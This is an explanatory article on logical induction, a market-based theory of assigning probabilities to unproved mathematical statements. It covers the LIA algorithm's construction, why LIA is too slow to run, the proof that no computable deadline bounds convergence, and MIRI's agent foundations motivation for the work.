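# The impracticality of logical induction and the decline of agent foundations research at MIRI

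## What logical induction is and what MIRI wanted from it

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) defined it and gave an algorithm for it. The paper's five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI systems more intelligent than people. The work was part of agent foundations, MIRI's research programme on the mathematical basis of reasoning and decision-making in idealised agents. MIRI later withdrew from that programme, and in 2024 it closed the research team. The mathematics starts from a gap in probability theory, and some of it is needed to judge the objections to logical induction and how much they had to do with the withdrawal.

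### Uncertainty about what already follows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, because one has not carried out the reasoning. For example, someone may know that a program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but never have worked out that digit. They have every fact they need to predict the output, and only more calculation will end their doubt. Uncertainty about the world is different because it comes from a missing fact. If a coin toss they did not see decided a program's input, they could learn the input by looking at the coin.

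Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. Let φ be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ, as it implies every truth of arithmetic, so Pr(φ) must be at least Pr(1+1=2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation makes Pr(φ) zero. Someone who has not calculated the digit should sensibly give φ a probability of about 10 per cent, but the laws forbid this. A perfect Bayesian, meaning a reasoner whose beliefs obey these laws exactly, must be at least as sure of every logical consequence as of 1+1=2. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an explainer from the month the paper appeared, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that equivalent statements must get equal probabilities and that every provable statement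 is equivalent to a trivial truth.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the rule about A and B until someone has proved that A implies B, but that doesn't settle what the probability should be before then. Mathematicians regularly judge how likely unproved statements are. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt inclined to trust the twin prime conjecture more, but they had no theory for working out how much more.

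### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats beliefs as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 per cent. The algorithm issues a new set of prices in each round, called a market day. The computing time for a market day is not fixed.

A deductive process runs alongside the market and outputs more proved statements each day. In the standard example, the list Dₙ for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is reliable but very slow, and the aim is for the market to price statements accurately before their proofs appear.

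A population of traders disciplines the prices. A trader is a strategy that takes the day number and all prices through that day, and returns an order to buy and sell. With φ at 40 cents and ψ at 30 cents, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs 60 cents. Orders must vary continuously with prices to handle statements that resemble the liar paradox, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys this statement at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other, there is no price at which trading stops. If the order changes continuously from buying to selling, it is zero at some price, and the market can settle there. A trader is efficiently computable if a computer can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

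To exploit the market is to make unbounded possible profits while risking only a bounded loss. Valuing a trader's shares takes some care, because many statements have no proof yet and some never will. The holdings on day n therefore get a value in each plausible world, that is, in each way of marking all statements true or false that propositional logic cannot rule out given Dₙ. Write Tᵢ for the trade on day i, cash included, and W(…) for the value of a portfolio in world W. The trader exploits the market if the numbers

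W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof is found on day t, there is a plausible world in which the shares are worthless and the trader has lost 50 cents on each. From day t onwards, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The loss was never more than 50 cents times t, and the profit grows without bound. Profit from arbitrage counts too, even if the statements never pay out. Suppose the deductive process proves that at least one of φ and ψ is true, and their shares are priced at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world, even if the axioms can never settle which one is true.

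A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. The criterion weakens the condition in an old argument for the laws of probability, which holds that a rational person's beliefs should never expose them to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose. That condition is too strict for anyone who isn't logically omniscient, since a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the client can win. Under the weaker condition, as Yuan describes it, a bookmaker with limited computing power cannot win arbitrarily large sums without also risking arbitrarily large losses.

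The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof constructs one, an algorithm called LIA. It simulates a growing pool of traders and searches each day for prices at which their combined strategy can gain almost nothing.

### How a trader punishes an undecided price

The simplest consequence of the criterion is that every price converges. If a price did not, there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that it fell below the lower and rose above the higher infinitely often. A trader could then buy a share below 40 cents, sell it above 60 cents and repeat. Each round trip would earn at least 20 cents and put less than a dollar at risk. Because the trader could do this forever, it would exploit the market, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

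The full proof changes this sketch in two ways. First, a rule that jumps from doing nothing to buying at 40 cents is not continuous, so the real trader starts to buy a little at 45 cents and reaches full size at 40. It phases in sales the same way between 55 and 60 cents. Second, the proof prevents overtrading. A strategy that buys 10 shares over a run of low days and sells them, then 100, then 1,000, makes money on every batch while its possible losses grow without limit. The real trader keeps its holding H between 0 and 1 share by never buying more than 1 − H or selling more than H. Garrabrant and colleagues then show that its cash is always at least −p + (ε/2)·V, where V is the total volume of shares it has traded. If the price swings forever, V grows without limit, and so does the trader's cash.

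This argument doesn't establish when a price will settle. It may swing between 40 and 60 cents a thousand times first. The trader will have made about $200, which the criterion allows because the sum is finite.

### What follows from the criterion

The results fall into twelve groups. Their proofs share a pattern, showing that if the prices lacked the property in question, some efficiently computable trader could exploit them.

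One group of properties concerns coherence in the limit. The prices converge to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refutable statements to 0, while statements that the axioms cannot settle end up strictly between 0 and 1. The limiting probability that either of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had coherence in the limit, and getting theorems to 1 is easy if an algorithm can wait for each proof.

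Learning patterns ahead of proof is harder. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and that takes ever longer to run on larger inputs. For each n, the statement "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but may take astronomically long to verify. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth such statement on day n tends to 1, however long verification would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the next ones. They call such learning "timely", meaning that for every margin of error ε there is a day N after which the price of the nth statement on day n is within ε of the right value. The definition places no limit on how large N may be, and they warn that convergence may take a very long time.

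When no efficient method can predict the answers, prices approach the frequency of each answer. If far-off digits of π are hard to predict, the probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent, which ordinary probability theory ruled out. Prices also become consistent with the logical relations between undecided statements. For the program above, the sum of the probabilities of "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" approaches 1 before anyone can run it.

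Calibration is guaranteed only under certain conditions. Among the statements in an efficiently computable sequence that the market prices near 80 per cent, the share that is true converges to about 80 per cent if it converges at all. It may not converge. Statements can come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with the truth of each cluster determined by its own unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 per cent on each statement is then right, even though there will be enormous runs in which every statement is true or every statement is false. A stronger result applies when feedback is good, meaning that an efficient procedure can determine whether earlier statements were true before the next price is due.

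The results about self-reference have no counterpart in formal proof. A logical inductor can assign prices to statements about its own prices, and those prices become accurate. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, its day-n price approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. Another result concerns trust in future beliefs. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on φ's later probability exceeding 95 per cent, is at least 95 per cent. Like the other results, this holds only with an error that vanishes as n grows.

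The number of results that follow from this one condition is the best evidence that it is natural. The paper collects seventeen properties that earlier writers had asked of good reasoning about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues built LIA to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derived ten more. They consider it unclear whether LIA has two of the remaining five. A third, that confidence in a general law should approach certainty as its instances accumulate, is impossible for any computable method that is coherent in the limit. LIA lacks the last two, efficiency and the ability to concentrate on questions that matter for a decision. They also acknowledge that readers may doubt how well LIA achieves a property that it has only asymptotically.

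### Why a safety organisation worked on this

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, had made the case for such work two years earlier. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of agent foundations that seeks complete, principled accounts of how an AI system should reason and decide, addressed the first question. Its four topics were logical uncertainty, decision theory, world-models that include the agent itself, and reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself.

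Soares and Fallenstein's argument begins with the weakness of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillator, had turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A far more capable system could find far stranger solutions outside the test environment and do much more harm. They therefore wanted a formal understanding of why a system should work. That understanding has two halves, a precise statement of the problem and an explanation of why a particular practical design solves it, and only the explanation has to wait for the design.

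Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but with this idea people can say what a practical chess program approximates and why its shortcuts deserve trust. Practical chess programs did turn out to search trees, and an ideal theory of reasoning helps in the same way only if the AI systems people build resemble it closely enough.

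Logical uncertainty mattered to this plan because almost all practical reasoning involves it. An agent that thinks through the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a piece of software, is estimating the result of a computation it has not finished, but game theory and standard probability theory assume it has finished. The problem is most severe for an AI system that designs a more intelligent successor. The system cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it would have to argue that the successor reasons as it does and that such reasoning is sound. In formal logic, arguments of that kind lead to contradiction. The self-trust of a logical inductor is a probabilistic analogue of the claim that its own reasoning is sound.

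Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that this work sounds like general AI theory rather than safety research. They granted that it might help people build any intelligent system, but thought it would help much more with safe ones, because a system built from poorly understood shortcuts might become very capable without anyone knowing how to align it. They also accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but judged that risk smaller than the risk of not preparing.

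Andrew Critch, who wrote the 2016 paper with four colleagues, gave a talk on the result at MIRI. The slides, *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, give a more modest reason for wanting such a result. People who want to think about very capable AI before it exists have no source code to study, so they assume that it will be good at things. If it is good at choosing actions, it roughly obeys rational choice theory, and if it is good at learning from evidence, it roughly obeys probability theory. There was no corresponding theory for a system that is good at reasoning with limited computing power, so Critch's slide has a row of question marks there. Critch had not expected a solution of this kind for at least a decade, and thought it suggested that other problems that had seemed out of reach, including decision theory, might be solved the same way.

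### What the paper concedes

In the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would supply a similar recipe for reasoning about logical facts, and an ideal against which engineers could check their approximations.

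"Logical Induction" lists the algorithm's drawbacks in its introduction. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about. Its good properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically, with poor convergence bounds. The paper calls its account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Readers discussed the second of these drawbacks within days. In the comments under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield said that the paper promised very little about directing effort at a chosen claim, although he thought a mathematician's reasoned belief in a particular conjecture was one of the most interesting things in the field. Mathematicians often get such beliefs from analogy. Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor does pick up analogies if someone can efficiently list two sequences of statements whose truth values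 usually agree. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real analogies take that form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

"Logical Induction" stated on publication that the method was impractical, so critics never had to prove it. The dispute is over what this shows. In 2016 MIRI considered the impracticality normal for an idealised theory, no worse than the impossibility of building the full game tree in chess.

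## Why the algorithm is too slow to run

LIA spends most of its computing time choosing a single day's prices, which it does with three subroutines. TradingFirm combines many traders into one, Budgeter limits what each of them can lose, and MarketMaker searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues define the algorithm in one line, which sets the prices for day n to MarketMaker's output given TradingFirm's order for that day and all earlier prices.

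### How LIA sets one day's prices

TradingFirm needs a list of every efficiently computable trader. No program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every possible program with every polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid order by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing that day. Every pair therefore behaves as an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears somewhere on the list. The trader in position k joins on day k, so the market has one trader on day 1 and 20 on day 20. Joining late costs a trader only a finite sum, so any trader that could exploit the market from the start still can.

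TradingFirm can't just add up the traders' orders, because a reckless trader's losses might cancel a clever trader's gains. Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to a fixed budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and its past trades have lost $6 in one of the plausible worlds, leaving it $4 in that world. If today's order would lose $8 there, Budgeter halves the order. It repeats the calculation for every plausible world and scales the order by the smallest factor it finds. If the trader's holdings have ever been worth minus $10 or less in a plausible world, Budgeter permanently stops it from trading.

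Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so TradingFirm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy's weight halves with each step down the list of traders and with each extra dollar of budget. With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unbounded gains while the others lost at most $2, so the combined trader would exploit the market too. LIA therefore only has to set prices that the combined trader can't exploit. The series of budgets is infinite, but above a certain size a budget never restricts the trader, so TradingFirm can add up all the copies with larger budgets in a single term.

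MarketMaker beats this opponent by reading its order before setting the prices. An order is a formula that gives the number of shares the trader will buy or sell at any prices the market might choose. MarketMaker's rule for adjusting a price is to add the number of shares ordered, without going above $1 or below $0:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the current prices)).

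If the rule leaves every price unchanged, then for each statement the trader is ordering nothing, buying at $1 or selling at $0. A share never pays more than $1, and selling at $0 brings in no money, so the trader cannot gain in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous function from a box to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Here the function is the rule, and the box is the set of possible price lists, with one side, running from 0 to 1, for each statement. Garrabrant and colleagues required orders to vary continuously with prices so that the theorem would apply.

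The prices at that point may be irrational. For example, a trader that orders 1 − 2p² shares at price p orders zero shares only when p is 1/√2, about 70.71 cents, and no fraction equals that exactly. MarketMaker therefore accepts any fractional prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in every world. The allowance is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so the total never reaches $1. If an efficiently computable trader exploited the market, the combined trader's gains would grow past any limit. No such trader can therefore exploit the market, so LIA is a logical inductor.

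MarketMaker checks every way of marking the statements true or false, including ways that contradict theorems already proved. Proofs affect prices only through Budgeter. Once the deductive process proves φ, a trader that bought φ cheaply has more money in its worst remaining world and can place larger orders. A trader that keeps betting against theorems runs out of budget. Over time, traders with good records come to dominate the combined order, which determines where MarketMaker can set prices.

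### The cost of searching for prices

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but gives no method of finding them, so Garrabrant and colleagues use brute force. MarketMaker goes through the possible lists of fractional prices one by one. For each list, it works out what the combined trader would order and what that order would gain in every world, and it stops at the first list that passes. The proof requires only that each check takes a finite time and that some list eventually passes.

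If the traders mention 20 statements on a given day and MarketMaker tries only whole-cent prices, each statement has 101 possible prices, so there are 101²⁰ price lists, or about 10⁴⁰. Each statement can be true or false, so there are 2²⁰ possible worlds, or about a million. Testing every list in every world takes up to about 10⁴⁶ checks. A computer that made 10¹⁸ checks a second would need about 4 × 10²⁰ years, roughly 30 billion times the age of the universe.

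These figures illustrate a worst case on a fixed grid of prices and do not come from "Logical Induction". The search might succeed early, but the example also leaves out several computations. To check a price list, MarketMaker needs the combined order at those prices, and Budgeter's scaling factor depends on up to a million worlds for each trader and each budget. With 20 traders and 100 budgets apiece, the total rises above 10⁴⁹ steps. Budgeter must also determine which worlds are plausible by testing truth values against all the theorems proved so far.

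Whole cents are also too coarse. On day 20 the combined trader may gain at most 2⁻²⁰ dollars, about a ten-thousandth of a cent. If the price grid has to be as fine as that limit, each price has about a million possible values, and 20 prices have about 10¹²⁰ combinations. The limit halves again the next day. The search in the 2016 paper tries finer and finer fractions, with no fixed grid, until it finds prices that work.

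The number of statements isn't limited to 20, either. If 20 traders each mention 20 different statements, there are 400, and even the whole-cent search takes up to about 10⁹²² checks. Each extra statement multiplies the work by 202, because it has 101 possible prices and can be true or false. So a computer a million times faster could handle only two or three more statements in the same time.

### Whether a better search would help

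For a single statement, MarketMaker could find a price much faster than by brute force. It could try 50 cents, then look higher if the trader buys and lower if it sells, halving the range each time. Seven tries would narrow the price to within a cent.

This stops working with two or more statements, because an order for φ may depend on the price of ψ. Even after a price ends trading in φ, a change in the price of ψ may start it again, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together.

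Continuity gives little help in finding a fixed point. With continuous orders, a small enough change in prices produces a small change in orders, but the change in prices may have to be very small. A trader can switch from buying to selling within a thousandth of a cent, and a search that moves in larger steps will jump over the price at which the trader stops buying. In the 2017 forum thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant wrote that finding fixed points is really hard without some property stronger than continuity. Anyone designing an algorithm would need a very good reason to put that task in its inner loop, the part that the computer repeats most often, and LIA has to solve a new fixed-point problem every market day. In the same comment, the participant defended the logical induction criterion and described using its ideas in research intended to bear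 on practical algorithms, but thought it unlikely that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor.

Game theory has the same difficulty. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Fixed Point Discussion*, an overview of fixed-point theorems and their uses, groups the construction of logical inductors with the proof that Nash equilibria exist, since both apply such a theorem very directly. It describes Nash equilibria as hard to compute, not unique and somewhat arbitrary. Complexity theorists have shown that approximating a Brouwer fixed point is in general as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium, since an efficient method for either would give one for the other. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular mixture of traders might be much easier to handle.

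LIA's prices can be arbitrary in the same way. Take a trader that follows the crowd and orders p − ½ shares of φ at price p, buying above 50 cents and selling below. At 50 cents it orders nothing. At $1 it buys half a share and at $0 it sells half a share, and neither trade can make a profit. MarketMaker can therefore accept $0, 50 cents or $1 as the price of φ, though these are very different probabilities that φ is true. It takes whichever comes first in its list of fractions. The search doesn't favour the most sensible price, although other traders may force the price elsewhere, on that day or later.

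### Why LIA has no definite running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker lists the fractions, and their definitions fix neither order. The list of traders only has to be computable and include each efficiently computable trader at least once.

That leaves a lot of freedom. Someone could put a million traders that never trade at the head of the list. For the first million days, MarketMaker would then have nothing to balance, so each day would take almost no time and every statement, including "1+1=2", would have a price of zero. The result would still be a logical inductor. If the list instead began with a program that places orders on a thousand statements on day 1, the market might never get through its first day on any real computer. The order of the fractions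 also matters. If a market's prices balance at 50 cents, a search that starts with simple fractions finds them much sooner than one that starts with a billion other price lists.

No simple label such as "doubly exponential" describes LIA's running time, and the 2016 paper gives none in its description of the construction. On a fixed grid, the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of statements. Turning this into a running time for day n requires knowing how many statements the first n traders mention that day. Each trader's output is bounded by a polynomial in n, but the list includes polynomials of every degree, and traders with higher-degree polynomials keep joining.

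The million idle traders also show that the time it takes to compute a day's prices means little on its own, since a market can compute them quickly if it learns almost nothing that day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect any logical inductor to face a trade-off between the time it takes to compute day n's prices and how quickly prices approach their final values. They left measuring that trade-off to others and suggested that it might be a good source of open problems.

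### What programmers have been able to run

A Python implementation of LIA contains versions of all three subroutines and can produce prices, but it leaves out the list of all possible traders. Users write the traders themselves and supply them one at a time. Even a test run would be impractical if the program had to search every possible computer program for useful traders.

Its demonstration uses three sentences, including "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal", and runs for two market days. One trader buys a share of "Socrates is a man" whenever the price is below 80 cents, but its order shrinks smoothly to zero as the price rises to 80 cents. The search returns a price of 80 cents, at which the trader orders nothing.

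This confirms that the parts fit together as the proof requires, but it is not evidence of how well LIA would learn mathematics. The properties proved in 2016 depend on the market resisting exploitation by every efficiently computable trader, and a market with a few chosen traders resists only those. Seeing the market learn a pattern that no one had written into a trader would require running the full list of traders, which the implementation avoids.

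### Faster than deduction, in market days

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors learn to respect patterns in logic "at a rate that outpaces deduction". They measure both processes in market days, not computing time.

For example, a program might take 2ⁿ steps on input n, or about a million steps on input 20. A proof that follows the program step by step has at least a million characters, so a deductive process that lists theorems by length of proof will not reach it before day 1,000,000. If the market has learned the pattern by day 20, it is ahead of deduction by almost a million market days. But running the program would still be far faster than using the market, because an ordinary laptop can run a million steps in a fraction of a second, while setting the prices for day 20 might take 10⁴⁶ checks.

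Each day, LIA also needs at least as much computing time as the deductive process, because Budgeter needs that day's list of theorems. If the process lists theorems by length of proof and proofs use 50 different symbols, there are about 10³⁴ possible strings of 20 characters on day 20, already too many to test one by one. A proof of 1,000 characters is short for a formal proof, but the process would not list a theorem with a proof of that length until day 1,000, when there would be about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings to test. The theory allows any computable deductive process, so a user could substitute a much better theorem prover. That would reduce the computing time for deduction but not for the search for prices.

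For some series of programs, once the market has learned to predict them, LIA's price for the nth program is ready before that program could have finished. This happens when the programs' running times grow faster than the time LIA takes to reach the end of day n, which is definite once the order of the traders and the fractions is fixed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove results that cover such cases. If an efficient method can list programs that all halt, then the day-n price of "the nth program halts" tends to $1, and they call the programs' running times "immaterial". They point out that a market that priced everything at $1 would achieve this too. It is harder to tell these programs apart from ones that provably never halt, for which a logical inductor's day-n price tends to zero. A related theorem covers programs that run forever even though the axioms cannot prove it. The market can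 never become certain about them, but its price for their halting within any computable number of steps tends to zero.

These are substantial theorems about what a computable reasoner can know, but their practical value is limited because LIA saves computing time only on programs that run for longer than it does. Nobody can run LIA for more than a few days on a few statements, so nobody could run those programs either.

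### The case for a slow construction

Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions to make the results clear and did not try to make the algorithm efficient. The logical induction criterion limits traders to polynomial time but requires only that the market's prices be computable. LIA can therefore take the time to work out how each trader would respond to every possible set of prices before setting its own, which is how it keeps traders from exploiting it. Proving that a computable logical inductor exists only requires describing a search that must end, and a faster search would have made the proof longer without making the theorem stronger.

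A participant in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* made a broader version of this defence. They saw logical induction as an existence proof that a reasoner can meet certain asymptotic demands, and said it was "not supposed to be a practical algorithm". They compared it with a standard result in the theory of machine learning. If a class of hypotheses is not too rich, a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on its data will come close to the best in the class, given enough data. Neural networks of a fixed size form such a class. Finding the network with the fewest errors is NP-hard, and most computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for such problems. Engineers instead use gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps that reduce its error. It works well, for reasons that theorists do not fully understand. The participant expected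 Solomonoff induction and logical induction to have efficient counterparts too, at least for some large and natural class of problems, although no one had found them.

The comparison shows that an ideal procedure can be hopelessly slow while a rough substitute for it succeeds, so logical induction shouldn't be dismissed just because a computer cannot run LIA. The comparison is weaker evidence that a substitute for LIA exists. Gradient descent was already training useful networks when people asked why it worked, whereas in 2017 logical induction had no practical method whose success needed explaining. Any such method would also have to replace more than the brute-force search, because the fixed-point problem and the endless list of traders would remain.

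Another participant in the thread agreed with much of this and thought that efficient approximations to logical induction should be able to complete each market day in a reasonable time. But they objected that no one could run enough days for the probabilities to become accurate, because no computable function gives the number of days required.

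## No computable limit on how long to wait

A faster computer would shorten each market day but would not reduce the number of days a logical inductor needs. Even if a logical inductor set each day's prices in a microsecond, its user would still have to decide when to stop it and trust the latest price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general method can determine when that should be.

### Why no program can set a deadline

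Imagine a deadline function f that takes a statement φ and a margin ε and returns a day number. It has to meet one condition:

if the axioms prove φ, then the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε).

With a margin of one cent, f would give a day after which the price of a provable statement always stayed above 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function meets the condition. Their result holds for every logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computations, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

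The proof uses f to build a program that decides whether any given statement is provable, which logicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible. The program takes φ and runs two searches side by side:

1. A proof search goes through all possible proofs. If it finds a proof of φ, the program answers "provable".
2. A price search goes through all days n and all margins 1/b. If it finds a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less, the program answers "not provable".

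If φ is provable, the proof search eventually succeeds, and the price search finds nothing because f rules out low prices after the deadline. If φ is not provable, the proof search finds nothing, but the price of φ settles somewhere below $1. If it settles at 97 cents, for example, it eventually stays below 98 cents, and the price search succeeds with b = 50. The price search has to try every margin because an unprovable statement might settle at 99.9 cents, which a check at 99 cents would miss. One of the two searches therefore always ends and correctly reports whether φ is provable. No program can do this for every φ, so f cannot be computable.

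The proof relies on the fact that the price of an unprovable statement φ never tends to $1. If it did, a trader could bet against φ once at 50 cents or more, once at 75 cents or more, once at 87.5 cents or more, and so on. These bets risk at most 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, or at most $1 in total. Because the axioms never prove φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is false and every bet has won at least 50 cents, so the trader would exploit the market.

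For any single provable statement, some day number is correct, and a trivial program could print it. The theorem rules out a method that works for all provable statements. For example, a computer can calculate a deadline of 10 to the power 10ᴸ days, divided by the margin, for a statement of L symbols. Some provable statement must therefore still have too low a price on some day after its deadline. If the deadline failed in only finitely many cases, a programmer could correct them by hand and produce a method that the theorem rules out, so it must fail in infinitely many.

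A participant in the 2017 forum thread about the paper made a similar point about precision. No computable function gives the day from which a price stays within a chosen distance of its final value, even if that distance is just under 50 cents. If one did, the price on that day would be above 50 cents for every provable statement and below it for every refutable one, because their prices end at $1 and zero. Sorting statements by these prices would produce a computable set that contained every provable statement and no refutable one, and logicians have proved that no such set exists. So no program can even compute, for every statement, a day by which its price will be above 50 cents if it is provable and below 50 cents if it is refutable.

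### Nonsense for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days

The criterion also places no limit on how bad the prices can be in the meantime. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations.

To see why, suppose markets A and B differ only in their first N days and a trader exploits B. A second trader can then exploit A. Its program contains B's prices for the first N days, and it makes no trades until those days are over. From then on it places the orders that the first trader would place in B. The two traders' winnings differ only by what the first trader won or lost in the first N days. That amount is bounded, so if the first trader's profits grow without limit, so do the second's. So if no efficiently computable trader can exploit A, none can exploit B.

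A market can therefore price "1+1=2" at zero and "1+1=3" at $1 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and still be a logical inductor. A trader who took one free share of "1+1=2" every day would make $10¹⁰⁰, but that profit is finite, so the criterion allows it. At one market day per microsecond, these prices would last for 10⁹⁴ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Every theorem that follows from the criterion, including those on calibration and self-trust, would still hold for this market.

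Nobody can tell from a finite record of prices whether a market is a logical inductor. The whole sequence would be one if the record continued with LIA's prices, but not if every statement were priced at zero from then on. An engineer who knows only that a program is a logical inductor therefore knows nothing about the prices it will produce this century. The properties proved in 2016 don't exclude a market that starts with nonsense, though nobody has proposed running one.

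A market day doesn't measure a fixed amount of progress either. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, renumbered as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, also form a logical inductor, over a deductive process that skips the same days. Day n of this new market is day 2 to the power 2ⁿ of the original, so its sixth day is the original's day 18,446,744,073,709,551,616. Even exponential-time traders can't exploit the new market, because a polynomial-time trader in the original could trade only on the kept days, when it has enough time to copy an exponential-time trader's calculation. Renumbering makes learning look much faster, but the theorem about deadlines applies to the new market as well.

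### Whether an asymptotic result should encourage anyone

MIRI's researchers had already noted the general problem in *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016). Some existing algorithms produced probabilities that became coherent in the limit, they wrote, but this gave only weak guarantees about finite approximations. Logical induction was a much stronger theory, and the 2017 thread was partly about whether it had overcome this weakness.

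The participant who raised the point about precision argued that it had not. In their view, an asymptotic result is a reason for practical hope only if good finite results usually come with it. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps is useless for an input of size 1,000, where it needs 10³⁶ steps, but its existence is still encouraging because a practical algorithm may well exist for the same problem. If a problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, however, few people will take an exponential-time one as a sign that the problem is easy in practice. They thought logical induction was roughly like this second case, with computability in place of efficiency. One would want to reduce the number of days, but it has already been proved that no computable function can bound it.

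They offered a closer comparison with randomised algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question correctly only slightly more than half the time. Each run may be quick, and a majority vote over enough runs will probably be right. But if the advantage over a coin toss is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the vote needs roughly 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) runs. Speeding up each run would make little difference, and they thought the same of speeding up each market day.

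This argument is strongest against logical induction as a general method for judging any mathematical statement. The impossibility proof depends on statements for which nobody can tell in advance whether a proof exists. The theorem does not rule out a computable deadline for statements about, say, what a program outputs within its first million steps, which can be settled by running the program. But the criterion alone doesn't provide such a deadline, since it permits 10¹⁰⁰ days of nonsense about these statements too.

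### The halting problem and other methods

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the limit on convergence to the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding in general whether a program will ever stop. Any method with the same aim faces the same limit, because the argument about 50 cents requires only that a computer can calculate the prices, that the prices of provable statements tend to $1, and that those of refutable statements tend to zero. Demski's 2012 algorithm, which was coherent in the limit, therefore has no computable deadline either. A plain search for proofs also has none, because a program that could calculate how long to search for a proof of φ before giving up would decide whether φ was provable.

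So the missing deadline is no reason to prefer another method that aims at the same limit. But a proof search has one advantage over the market, because finding a proof settles the question. A price of 99 cents on day 1,000 might be close to its final value or might later fall to zero, and the price doesn't show which. The halting problem explains why nobody can give a general deadline, but it gives no reason to expect good prices within a reasonable time.

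### Other asymptotic theories

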